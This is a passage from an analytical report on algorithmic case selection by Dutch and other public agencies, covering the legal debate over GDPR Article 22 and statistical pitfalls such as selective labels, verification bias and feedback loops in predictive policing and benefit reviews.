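The ministry sent ten sample selection rules, and the firm considered eight of them to be profiling, including one for people who deduct mortgage interest for the first time. Of the other two, one applies a statutory limit and one checks a fact. Ten profiling rules among a thousand are enough to make the whole system profiling. The distinction is hard to draw, and the firm changed its mind about one benefits rule between January and March. That rule sends claims for the day care of five-year-olds to an official,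 and the firm dropped its objection when the ministry explained that the rule followed from the compulsory school age.

Pels Rijcken then treated the choice between a manual check and automatic processing as a decision in its own right. The computer makes that choice alone, so in the firm's view it is solely automated. This allowed the firm to avoid a dispute about how to read the SCHUFA judgment. One can read it as a rule for cases where one organisation calculates the score and another acts on it, or as a broader rule under which "solely" also covers decisions that depend mainly on a score. The tax service both sorts and assesses the returns, so the choice of reading would matter a great deal if the final assessment were the decision at issue.

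The firm thought a check probably affects people significantly, which was the remaining question. A taxpayer who receives questions must cooperate by law, has to spend more time on the return and may wait longer for the assessment. Officials are more likely to find irregularities in a return they read, and a check in one year may lead to checks in later years. Some rules select groups that make more mistakes, such as people who have just started a business, and the firm noted that a check can be harder on financially vulnerable people.

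Dutch judgments have supported this view. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal held that a fraud score the taxi platform Ola gave its drivers significantly affected them, even though Ola used the score only internally and had classed the drivers in the case as "not suspicious". In 2020 a court in The Hague had reached a similar view about SyRI, a government system that flagged people as fraud risks, partly because agencies could store a risk report for two years. These comparisons are helpful but not close, because Ola's score could lead to a driver losing his licence and implied a serious accusation, whereas a question about mortgage interest does neither.

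The firm conceded that a manual check technically does not, by itself, change what a person owes by law, but replied that in practice a check makes an adverse outcome more likely. The tax service may also check anyone, so nobody has a right to avoid a check. The firm answered that using a general power selectively can still have significant consequences for those selected. It stressed that no court had decided a case like this one, and that its conclusions applied only to the facts it had received.

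Çapkurt writes that the opinion alarmed the Dutch cabinet because no sector had a specific law on risk profiling, so all such selection by public bodies would have been unlawful. The data protection authority's five conditions offered the cabinet a way to avoid this outcome.

### The case against the regulator's conditions

Çapkurt, who teaches administrative law at Leiden, published her critique of that advice in the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a Dutch law journal, in April 2025. She argues that most of the five conditions have nothing to do with whether Article 22 applies. Other parts of the GDPR require agencies to test for discrimination beforehand and periodically, and to tell people about the profiling. An agency that does all this could still be making solely automated decisions, and finding out requires applying the Court's three conditions.

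The condition on human intervention is relevant, but in her view the authority misunderstood it by asking whether the official knows how the selection rule works. Article 22 doesn't require any particular knowledge. It is meant to prevent the score alone from deciding whether an inspector visits. An official who always follows the algorithm adds nothing, however well they understand it, and one who considers the whole file may well be deciding independently without ever having heard of the algorithm.

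She also rejects the authority's argument that anyone who applies for money must expect some checking. She agrees that people should expect checks, but says that whether a check takes place should not depend only on a profiling algorithm. Where it does, the choice to investigate is probably an Article 22 decision. The state advocate agrees with her on this point.

Two Dutch systems show how her test works. In 2023 Amsterdam tried out an algorithm called Slimme Check ("smart check") on 1,582 applications for social assistance, and it flagged 408. Staff then worked through a six-question checklist before deciding whether an application needed further investigation. They could disagree with the algorithm and looked at other facts, so Çapkurt concludes this was probably not an Article 22 decision.

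The other system was the risk model that the Dutch benefits service used until 2020 for childcare and housing benefits. Officials knew the files they received were high-risk but not why. Some told investigators from the accountancy firm PwC that they might have searched especially carefully for evidence to confirm the score. In joint projects with other agencies, the benefits service put forward 561 addresses as suspicious, 56 of them solely because of the score. That looks much more like the SCHUFA case. But PwC could not reconstruct how far the scores had influenced decisions about individuals, so nobody can establish whether the service broke Article 22.

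Çapkurt calls this the weak spot of Article 22. Whether the article applies depends on how a score influences the people who receive it, and only the agency can document that. The Court could decide the SCHUFA case because the facts about the banks' refusals were clear. When parliament asked for an inventory of the government's profiling tools, the cabinet declined, saying that the tools fell outside Article 22 under the data protection authority's advice. Çapkurt finds this backwards, since nobody can say that a tool falls outside the ban without knowing its effect. In August 2025 the authority demanded that the tax administration test its selection tools, which at least puts the work on the body that holds the records.

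Her other objection is that the authority left out the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Collecting and analysing personal data to profile people interferes with that right, so the agency needs a legal basis, which must be more precise the more serious the interference is. The SyRI legislation failed this test in 2020. In 2017 the Dutch supreme court ruled that the tax inspector lacked a sufficiently precise legal basis for using a year of motorway camera images to check drivers' mileage records.

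Article 8 has practical advantages for a claimant. A court can apply it without knowing how a score influenced an official. Dutch courts also usually exclude evidence that an agency gathered in breach of a fundamental right, but they don't automatically do so for a breach of the GDPR. Relying on Article 8 won't necessarily stop risk profiling, though. The highest Dutch court for social security accepts the general power to investigate social assistance claims as a basis for it, provided the agency can explain to the person why it checked them.

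### What the courts have not settled

No court has ruled directly on whether selection for an ordinary check is an Article 22 decision. Pels Rijcken expected judges to consider the effects that may follow from a selection, even when the selection itself has none, but could not cite a judgment to support this. Almost every step in an administrative process might eventually lead to something serious, so counting all possible effects could bring even the routine sorting of post under Article 22. But if possible effects never counted, an agency could escape Article 22 by dividing any automated decision into steps that each look harmless.

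Courts also haven't decided how to treat the returns that no official reads. The state advocate thought that selection probably has legal effect for the people who filed them too, because it sends their returns to a computer that issues a binding assessment. The authority treats the assessment as a separate decision that the profiling has not influenced. That position is easier to defend when the computer accepts the taxpayer's own figures than when an official would have noticed a deduction the taxpayer had forgotten to claim.

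A ruling for the critics would probably not end algorithmic selection. Under the GDPR's preamble, national law may permit automated decisions to monitor and prevent tax fraud. Parliament could therefore authorise agencies to sort returns this way, but it would have to write safeguards into the law, and the agencies would have to explain publicly how they choose cases.

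## The view that an agency cannot judge a model from the cases it picked

An agency that publicly defends its choice of cases usually points to what its reviews found. Statisticians object that those findings come only from cases the model picked. They argue that review results alone are not enough to calculate some of the most familiar measures of accuracy, and that trying to do so gives badly wrong answers. The objection holds even if officials judge every file perfectly.

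### What the records leave out

Let X be what the agency has on file about a claim, such as the claimant's income and past payments. Let Y be 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and let S be 1 if an official examined the claim and 0 if not. To judge a model, the agency has to compare the model's scores with P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that a claim with a given file is wrong. But review results supply only P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), the probability that such a claim is wrong given that an official examined it.

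If the file alone determines who gets a review, the two probabilities are equal wherever both exist. If officials never review claims with a particular file, the second probability does not exist for that file. If officials also use information outside the file to choose claims, the two probabilities can differ.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) write the recorded outcome as a product, S × Y in this report's notation. The product is 1 for a wrong claim that somebody examined and 0 for both correct claims and wrong claims that nobody examined, so a database that stores outcomes this way does not distinguish the last two. They warn that accuracy figures computed from observed outcomes may overstate how well a system performs. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy,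 and an assessor who relied on such figures could pass a system that falls short.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term "selective labels" for this problem in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper about comparing machine predictions with human decisions. In their bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant will fail to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

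In bail and lending, the known outcomes are those of people whom someone judged safe, while in tax and welfare they are those of people whom a model judged suspect. Either group can differ greatly from everyone who could have been selected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on repayments, against 39% of those the company accepted in the normal way. For a benefits agency the difference is reversed, because the claims it reviews are worse than the rest.

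### Apparent and true accuracy

In the running example, the model flags 500 of 10,000 claims and catches 150 of the 1,000 wrong ones. To calculate the model's accuracy, the share of all claims that it sorts correctly, someone has to decide how to treat the 9,500 claims that nobody opened. The easiest option is to count them as correct, and another is to leave them out.

| Measure | Unopened claims counted as correct | Reviewed claims only | True figure for all claims |
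|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 30% | 88% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 0% | 96.1% |
| Hit rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Specificity is the share of correct claims that the model leaves unflagged. On the reviewed claims alone, it is 0% for any model, because the model flagged all 350 correct claims in that group. Recall is 100% in both of the first two columns because the only wrong claims on record are the ones the model flagged.

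Counting unopened claims as correct gives an accuracy of 96.5%, since the model appears to have made only 350 mistakes. It also made 850 mistakes among the unopened claims, so its true accuracy is 88%. A model that flagged no claims would score 90%. This is a reason to distrust accuracy when most claims are correct, because it treats an unnecessary review and a missed overpayment as equally bad. The agency would still be worse off without its model, which finds three times as many wrong claims as a random sample of the same size.

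An agency may count unopened claims as correct without ever deciding to, simply because a database field reads "no error found" by default. Medical researchers make the same assumption deliberately. When they train models to predict illnesses such as sepsis from laboratory results, they define patients with no test result as healthy, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024). The paper uses the term "disparate censorship" for the combination of this assumption with testing that differs between groups.

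The same combination would distort the results in the earlier example of two groups of 5,000 claimants each. Officials find 120 wrong claims in Group A and 30 in Group B because the model flags four times as many people from Group A. If the agency treats all other claims as correct, it will record an error rate of 2.4% for Group A and 0.6% for Group B, although the true rate is 10% in both. An analyst who saw those records would probably conclude that the extra scrutiny of Group A was justified.

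### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors ran into this problem decades before computer scientists named it. Patients with suspicious scans usually have a biopsy and patients with clear scans usually don't, so a hospital checking the accuracy of its scans has few biopsy results for the clear ones. In 1983, Begg and Greenes called the resulting error "verification bias" and proposed a correction.

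Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example. A clinic scans 500 people and finds something abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Calculated only from the people who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity (the medical word for recall) is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 out of 60, or 58%.

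Begg and Greenes's method assumes that people without biopsies resemble those with biopsies who had the same scan result. Doctors found cancer in two-thirds of the people they checked after an abnormal scan, so the clinic would expect about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. They found it in one in eight of those they checked after a normal scan, so the clinic would expect 50 among all 400 people with normal scans. Sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%, and specificity is 91%. From the biopsied people alone, the clinic would have thought that its scan missed very few cancers but raised many false alarms, when it actually missed many cancers and raised few false alarms. As in the benefits example, using only the checked cases makes sensitivity, or recall, look too high and specificity too low.

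The clinic could make this correction only because 40 people with normal scans had biopsies. Even so, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if two of those 40 people had cancer and 87% if one did. Cronin and Vickers comment that no robust method should give such different results because of one patient in 500. An agency that never reviews unflagged claims lacks the data to make any such correction.

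Some reasons for leaving people unchecked are good. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, note that a surgeon cannot take a biopsy when a scan for cancer that has spread does not show where to take it from. They also note that doctors now consider a risky test for blood clots in the lung unethical for low-risk patients. A tax authority can likewise say that it spares most people trouble by not checking them.

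Researchers sometimes use a weaker check for cases that did not get the full one, which causes a different error. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether a simple arm-straightening test could rule out a broken elbow. The doctors planned X-rays for patients who did badly on the test and followed up the others by telephone 7 to 10 days later. However, 181 of the patients who did well also had an X-ray. Using those X-rays, de Groot and colleagues estimated that a good result ruled out a fracture less reliably than the study had reported, and less reliably than the 97% that doctors wanted. An agency makes a similar mistake if it assumes that an unflagged claim was correct because nobody has reported the claimant since.

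Medical researchers had a name for this problem, verification bias, but often overlooked it. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found unrecognised verification bias in 26%. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54%.

### What a hit rate can and cannot establish

The hit rate is 30% in every column of the table because it covers only the flagged claims, all of which officials have opened. A department's reported hit rate is therefore accurate, as long as officials judge the claims correctly.

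The hit rate is less reliable if something besides the model affects which cases get reviewed. De Groot and colleagues explain that the medical equivalent of the hit rate stays correct when the test result alone decides who is checked further, but becomes biased when doctors also use other information about the patient. In some tax reviews, IRS staff similarly screen a model's picks first. Suppose staff in the benefits agency set aside 100 of the 500 flagged claims because they look harmless, and only 5 of those 100 are wrong. Officials then examine the other 400 claims and find 145 wrong ones. The staff's screening has raised the hit rate to 36%, but the model's own rate is still 30%.

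A correct hit rate is also enough to compare two models that have both been in use. If an agency randomly splits its claims in half, runs a different model on each half and reviews 250 claims from each, the model with more hits also has the higher recall, apart from chance. This is because the total number of wrong claims, though unknown, should be about the same in both halves. So the claim that an agency cannot judge a model from the cases it picked is too strong. The agency can learn from its hits which of two models in use does better, though not how many wrong claims either one misses.

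Selection can make a model look worse than it is on measures of ranking. Data scientists often measure ranking with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the model in the running example puts claims into four bands.

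| Score band | Reviewed? | Claims | Wrong claims | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Yes | 250 | 90 | 36% |
| High | Yes | 250 | 60 | 24% |
| Middle | No | 4,500 | 650 | 14% |
| Low | No | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |

The model's AUC is 0.69 across all 10,000 claims but only 0.57 on the 500 reviewed claims. It is fairly good at telling a suspicious claim from an ordinary one, but the reviewed claims are all suspicious, so the 0.57 measures only how well it ranks those against each other, which is much harder. An agency that looked only at the 0.57 might drop a useful model.

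Credit scoring usually shows the opposite error. Kozodoi and colleagues write that lenders overestimate a model's performance when they evaluate it on accepted applicants. One likely reason is that lenders also train the model on accepted applicants, so the test cases resemble its training data more closely than the applicants the lender used to reject. Both effects can occur in the same agency, which cannot tell from its records which is larger.

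### Cases that have no chance of a review

A standard way to correct a skewed sample is to give more weight to the kinds of case it under-represents. If officials examine one in ten claims from self-employed people, each examined claim can count as ten. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of selection, a condition known as positivity.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that positivity, the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome recorded, is rarely reasonable when labels are selective. Nobody records the outcomes of the cases that people find easiest to dismiss. In their example from New Hampshire, defendants may be ineligible for pretrial release if police arrested them for murder. Weighting cannot recover how these defendants would have behaved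 if released, because there are no released defendants of that kind to give extra weight to. A model's predictions about them are extrapolated from other people.

A fixed cut-off is an extreme version of this. Every claim above it is reviewed and no claim below it is, so the condition fails for 9,500 claims out of 10,000. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) describes the same problem at insurers. They can establish fraud with confidence only by investigating, and they commonly investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never those at the bottom. A cut-off that moves with the budget, as at the IRS, helps a little. It brings in some cases from just below the usual line but none from far below it.

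De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much this matters on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the county learns whether a child was later placed outside the home only for the investigated reports. The researchers used 83,311 reports from 2010 to 2014, each with more than 800 variables. They trained one model to predict the call workers' decisions, which were recorded for every report, and another to predict placement from the investigated reports alone. Then they looked at the reports that the first model predicted with high confidence the workers would reject. If the second model rated many of those as high risk, either the workers or the model had to be wrong.

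The two models mostly agreed on the real data, which is reassuring about that hotline but does not prove that both were right. The researchers then altered the data so that workers passed on only the reports the first model was most confident about, and every other report was harmless. A model trained on the investigated reports failed to recognise those harmless reports. This failure appeared only when the researchers added the rejected reports to the test, using the workers' judgement in place of the missing outcomes. An agency can use this test only if it is willing to assume that its officials are right whenever they consistently ignore a kind of case.

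### Testing a new model on the old model's picks

When agencies replace a model, the natural way to choose a successor is to try the candidates on past cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes doing this as a graduate student for a company that made small loans. If the new system would have rejected a loan that the loan officers had approved, he could check its decision because the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. But the company had no repayment records for applicants the officers had turned down, so he could not check the new system's decisions to approve them.

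A benefits agency can easily check the cases that a new model would drop from the old model's list, but it cannot check the cases the new model would add. This favours new models that agree with the old one.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks that the old model also flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong claims among those (known) | 128 | 40 |
| Picks that nobody has opened | 100 | 400 |
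| Wrong claims among those (hidden) | 22 | 140 |
| Hit rate if unopened claims count as correct | 25.6% | 8% |
| True hit rate | 30% | 36% |

Candidate B would find 30 more wrong claims than Candidate A, but in the test it seems to find fewer than a third as many. Most of its picks are claims that the old model passed over, and the test counts all of these as false alarms.

Leaving the unopened claims out of the test is better but still misleading. The hit rates are then 32% for A and 40% for B, so the order is right, but both figures are too high. Two models picked each of the remaining claims, and such claims are more likely to be wrong than those only one model picked. B's figure also rests on only 100 claims. The records don't show whether B's 400 unopened picks are correct or wrong, so its true hit rate could be anywhere from 8% to 88%. For A the range is 25.6% to 45.6%. An agency that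 dislikes uncertainty may choose A just because its range is narrower.

Researchers have made the same mistake when testing methods meant to correct it. Kozodoi and colleagues note that most studies of ways to correct for missing data on rejected loan applicants tested those methods on accepted applicants, because they had no other data. Using their randomly approved loans, they compared this kind of test with one on a random sample and concluded that testing on accepted applicants gives misleading results. They also found that lenders had more to gain from evaluating their models properly than from trying to improve their training data.

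If the agency trains each new model on the cases the previous one picked, the preference for agreement grows with each version.

### When officials choose cases too

In the discussion so far, a computer has selected every case using information on file. In practice officials also pick cases themselves, and they often know things that are not in the file. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social worker who considers what a caller says when deciding whether to recommend an investigation. D'Amour calls such information "intangibles".

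Suppose 100 claimants have identical files, and 10 of their claims are wrong. An official speaks to all 100 and reviews the 10 claims whose owners gave odd answers, and 6 of those are wrong. In the records, 60% of the reviewed claims with this kind of file are wrong, although the true rate is 10%. A model trained on these records would flag everyone with such a file for review. Weighting does not help, because the odd answers that distinguished the reviewed claimants were never written down.

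The opposite can happen if officials set aside cases for a good reason that they don't record. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders who reject an applicant with a court judgment for debt despite a favourable model score. The remaining borrowers then look safer than their recorded details suggest.

Nobody can test for this with the records alone. De Groot and colleagues point out that methods for filling in missing results assume the records show why those results are missing, and that checking this assumption would require information that isn't in the records. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), existing methods for designing and testing models on selected data make the same assumption, and ignoring unrecorded factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

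Agencies that let a computer select every case are better off in this one respect, as long as they keep track of how it works. Kozodoi and colleagues accept that a lender can treat the file as the full explanation for its choices if it always follows its model and documents every change to the model. Some of the Dutch public bodies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed could not meet that condition because they were still working out which selection tools they had.

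A strict cut-off, however, leaves whole classes of claim unexamined, whereas officials who follow hunches and tip-offs sometimes open files that the model ranks near the bottom. Their choices cover more kinds of case than the model's, but an analyst usually can't reconstruct their reasons. An agency that uses both methods should at least record which one selected each case. Otherwise it can't tell whether the hit rate it reports reflects the model's choices or the officials'.

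## The view that investigation results teach the model to repeat itself

Agencies often build a new model from the results of reviews that the old one prompted. Critics say that officials who examine one group more than another will find more errors there because they looked more, and that the new model will then send them back to the same group. This criticism covers at least three problems, which people often present as one, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. An agency may count the errors it found without adjusting for how many claims it reviewed. It may stop reviewing a type of claim because early reviews happened to find few errors. Or its officials may catch a larger share of the errors in some people's claims than in others'.

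### Counting the errors found

Suppose 10% of claims are wrong in each of two groups. Last year officials reviewed 300 claims from Group A and 200 from Group B, and found 30 wrong claims in A and 20 in B. The agency divides its next 500 reviews in proportion to the wrong claims found. Group A again gets 300 reviews, which again turn up about 30 wrong claims, so the 60/40 split continues. It doesn't widen, but the results won't correct it.

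Some rules give more weight to past finds. If the agency allocates reviews in proportion to the square of the finds, the ratio between the groups is 900 to 400 in the first year and grows after that. The table shows Group A's share of the reviews under three rules.

| | By finds | By the square of finds | By finds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Year 1 | 60% | 69% | 50% |
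| Year 2 | 60% | 84% | 50% |
| Year 3 | 60% | 96% | 50% |

An agency is unlikely to square its finds on purpose, but ranking groups by past finds and stopping at a cut-off has an even stronger effect, because it could give Group A every review from the first year. The remedy, shown in the last column, is to divide finds by reviews. Thirty finds in 300 reviews and 20 in 200 are both 10%, so the agency can see that the groups have the same rate of finds.

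The best-known demonstration of this loop concerns PredPol, a company that sold police departments forecasts of where crime would occur. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated the use of PredPol's published algorithm in Oakland, California, by running it on the city's police records of drug crime. In those records, two mostly poor and non-white areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city, although a national health survey suggested that drug use varied little from place to place. They found that the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

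In that result, the algorithm only reproduced the pattern in its starting data, so there was no feedback loop yet. To create one, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers sent to a targeted place would find 20% more crime there, and added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

The 20% was an assumption that nobody had measured. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, also pointed out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Lum and Isaac answered a related objection, about their estimates of drug use, in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. They wrote that the loop doesn't depend on those estimates, because even representative crime data become unrepresentative once the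 algorithm directs the patrols. That holds if officers find extra crime where the algorithm sends them and the algorithm doesn't correct for it.

### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically why such a loop occurs. They represented the police records as an urn that starts with one ball for each past incident, coloured according to which of two areas it happened in. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the only officer to the area of that colour. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B. If the officer finds one, another ball of that colour goes into the urn; otherwise the urn stays the same.

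If the urn holds n_A balls for area A and n_B for area B, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is:

n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

An unbiased record would add A balls at the rate λ_A ÷ (λ_A + λ_B). The actual rate also depends on n_A and n_B, which reflect where officers went before.

When the two areas have equal crime rates, λ cancels out and only past visits matter. The share of A balls then settles at a value that chance determines. According to Ensign and colleagues, this value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 30 balls for A and 20 for B, as in the example of the two groups, the final share averages 60% and will usually lie between about 46% and 74%. Two agencies with identical claimants and records could therefore end up with different splits, and neither would discover that the groups are alike.

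When the rates differ, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate. If A has a crime rate of 10% and B has 11%, the urn converges to B with certainty, and the officer stops going to A.

This theorem applies only in the very long run. Suppose the urn starts with 30 balls for A and 20 for B, and B has the 11% rate. Ignoring chance, the update rule implies that B would catch up with A only after about 33,000 visits, or about 65 years at 500 visits a year. B would need tens of trillions of finds to reach a 90% share. An agency whose groups differed this little would never notice the runaway effect.

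The drift was much faster in Ensign and colleagues' simulations, which used Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. One area had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day and the other 2.82, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days it received practically all of them. The areas differed more than in the 10% and 11% example, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate a model trained only on recent data. Ensign and colleagues saw similar results without the disappearing balls, so the direction of the drift doesn't depend on them.

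Their correction is to keep fewer finds from the places that officers visit most. After a find, someone draws a second ball, and the new ball goes in only if the two colours differ. If 60% of the balls belong to A, the urn keeps 40% of the finds in A and 60% of those in B. In the two-group example, 30 finds become 12 and 20 finds also become 12. In general, if p is A's share of the balls, the chance of adding an A ball is p × λ_A × (1 − p), and the chance of adding a B ball is (1 − p) × λ_B × p. Both contain p × (1 − p), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true rates, λ_A to λ_B. This works like the weighting used for other skewed samples and has the same effect as dividing finds by reviews.

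Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol by filtering the incidents fed into it. Across 300 simulated years, the uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not converge to the right ratio. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in whether or not an officer visits the area. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in area A and 20% in area B, and the records give equal weight to residents' reports and officers' finds. Ensign and colleagues' formula then gives A 27% of the visits. Without the reports A would get none, and if visits were proportional to crime rates it would get 33%. Benefit agencies' tip-offs and employer data could have a similar effect.

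But reports also have gaps. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, which used only crimes that victims had reported. The simulation predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims rarely went to the police, whatever the real crime rate there.

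### Whether the loop always grows

Semsar and colleagues' simulation suggests that feedback is more erratic than the urn model implies. They used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols, beginning in January 2019. They compared PredPol with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crimes have recently clustered. They ran each method in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether crimes reported by residents counted.

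Under PredPol, the distribution of police between neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight settings. Under hot spots policing, it became more unequal in six of the eight settings with a month of data and in three with at least a year of data, so using data from a longer period apparently slows the feedback loop. PredPol was still fairer on average over the 300 days in most settings, because it started from a more even distribution.

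The gap between Black and white neighbourhoods sometimes narrowed, and in those settings the model was drifting towards the group that had received less police attention at the start. When the researchers gave PredPol only records of aggravated assault, attention drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes it drifted towards white ones in most settings. They concluded that amplification can subside for a time and then return, whereas in the urn model it grows constantly. They acknowledge that they treated recorded crimes as all crimes and ignored any effect of patrols on crime. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how much bias a real city would see, but they are good evidence that nobody can assume in advance which group a loop will harm.

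### What carries over to benefit reviews

A police patrol that finds nothing usually adds nothing to the crime data, and Ensign and colleagues' urn model leaves such visits out. A benefit or tax review that finds nothing is still recorded, for example as "no change" at the IRS. A classifier trained on both outcomes estimates the share of reviewed claims that were wrong, which already adjusts for the number of reviews. An agency that trains its model this way largely avoids the simplest version of the loop.

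An agency can still create a feedback loop by counting unopened claims as correct, because it is then in effect not dividing the errors found by the number of reviews. It can also create one by using a person's earlier flags or corrections as a reason to flag them again, because the people reviewed most will have the longest records even if they make no more mistakes than anybody else. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) uses an urn model to simulate courts scoring the same people repeatedly. In the simulation, a bias too small to detect in any one decision grew over successive decisions into a visible difference between groups. Agencies usually test a score at one point in time, which would miss this growth.

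Ensign and colleagues also define good policing as sending each area a share of the officers equal to its share of the crime, a premise that fits benefit reviews badly. Most tax authorities and benefit agencies instead want to find as many errors as they can with the staff they have. If 11% of claims were wrong in one group and 10% in the other, an agency that knew both rates exactly and had no other aim would spend every review on the first group. A lopsided allocation therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned something false. One can still object that a one-point difference doesn't justify reviewing only one group, but that objection concerns the agency's aim, and better data would not resolve it.

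Ensign and colleagues also assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. They warn that if this is false, the loop remains and their correction might no longer work.

### Giving up on a type of claim too early

Dividing errors found by claims reviewed doesn't help with types of claim that nobody reviews any more. Suppose 12% of claims from people with two part-time jobs are wrong. If officials review 20 of them, there is about an 8% chance (0.88²⁰) that they find no errors. If the model stops selecting these claims as a result, the record will still show 0 errors in 20 reviews ten years later. An agency with 50 such types of claim would expect to stop reviewing about four of them in this way.

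By contrast, when the model overestimates the risk of a type of claim, further reviews correct the mistake. If only 5% of these claims are wrong but the first 20 reviews happen to find three errors, the model will send officials more of them, and the recorded rate will fall towards 5%. Underestimates don't attract the reviews that would expose them, so after some years most of the model's remaining mistakes will be about claims that it wrongly ranks as safe.

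Starting with more reviews helps little when the types of claim have similar error rates. Suppose the agency knows that another type has an error rate of 10%, and switches to it if the two-job claims show a lower rate. If the true rate for two-job claims is 12%, the chance that they look worse than the other type is 29% after 20 reviews and still 23% after 100. The agency loses little by switching, though, because the rates differ by only two points. If 30% of the two-job claims were wrong, the chance of dropping them after 20 reviews would be below 1%. A model that never experiments is therefore more likely to miss many slightly better targets than a single very good one, unless its early records contained few cases of the very good one.

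Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem, after the nickname for slot machines. A gambler has to choose between machines with unknown payouts and sees only the result of the one played. A "greedy" player always picks the machine with the best record so far. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) proved that this player can get stuck for good if the problem allows a "decoy", a false description of the machines that makes an inferior machine look best but is right about what that machine pays. Similarly, if an agency wrongly believes that 5% of two-job claims contain errors, it reviews the type with a 10% error rate instead and finds errors in 10% of them, as it expected. Because it no longer reviews two-job claims, it sees no evidence that its belief about them is wrong.

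Slivkins and colleagues show that the chance of getting stuck is above zero but may be very small, and their proof starts the player with a single observation of each option. They also show that when each choice comes with information about the case, as with benefit claims, the greedy player can succeed if the cases are diverse and a simple formula links their features to the outcome, because every review then provides information about other kinds of cases. If the only link is that similar cases have similar outcomes, the player fails in nearly all problems. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a 2023 proof that, in the basic problem without such links, the chance of failure remains substantial even when the player starts with many observations.

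A simple formula is not always enough, as Revelas and colleagues found when they simulated an insurer's fraud investigations. Each claim had two characteristics, scored from 0 to 1, and the true weight of each in predicting fraud was 1. The model's initial estimates of these weights were 2 and 1. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted risk, which always scored 1 on both characteristics. Results from such claims reveal the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately, so the estimates settled on wrong values even as new results came in.

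When the simulated insurer sometimes investigated lower-ranked claims, the estimates settled on the true weights. The simulation is small, and Revelas and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when a selection rule will lead to correct estimates. But the simulation does show how a model can predict well for the claims it picks while being wrong about the rest.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that retraining a model only on cases above its own cut-off can, in one step, take it as far from the right model as its settings allow, even if people don't change their behaviour in response to it.

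In terms of benefits, their example is an agency where every claim is wrong. Type X makes up 90% of claims and type Y the other 10%. The model has a single weight, which raises the score of Y and lowers the score of X by the same amount. Once the weight is above zero, officials review only Y. Every claim they open is wrong, so retraining pushes the weight up to its limit, even though the best weight is zero. X then gets the lowest score the model can give.

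The example is deliberately extreme. A model that could score the two types separately would have no evidence about X, and would not have to rate X as safe. The proof shows that retraining on selected cases comes with no general guarantee, but it does not show how often agencies are harmed this way.

### Finding more errors in one group

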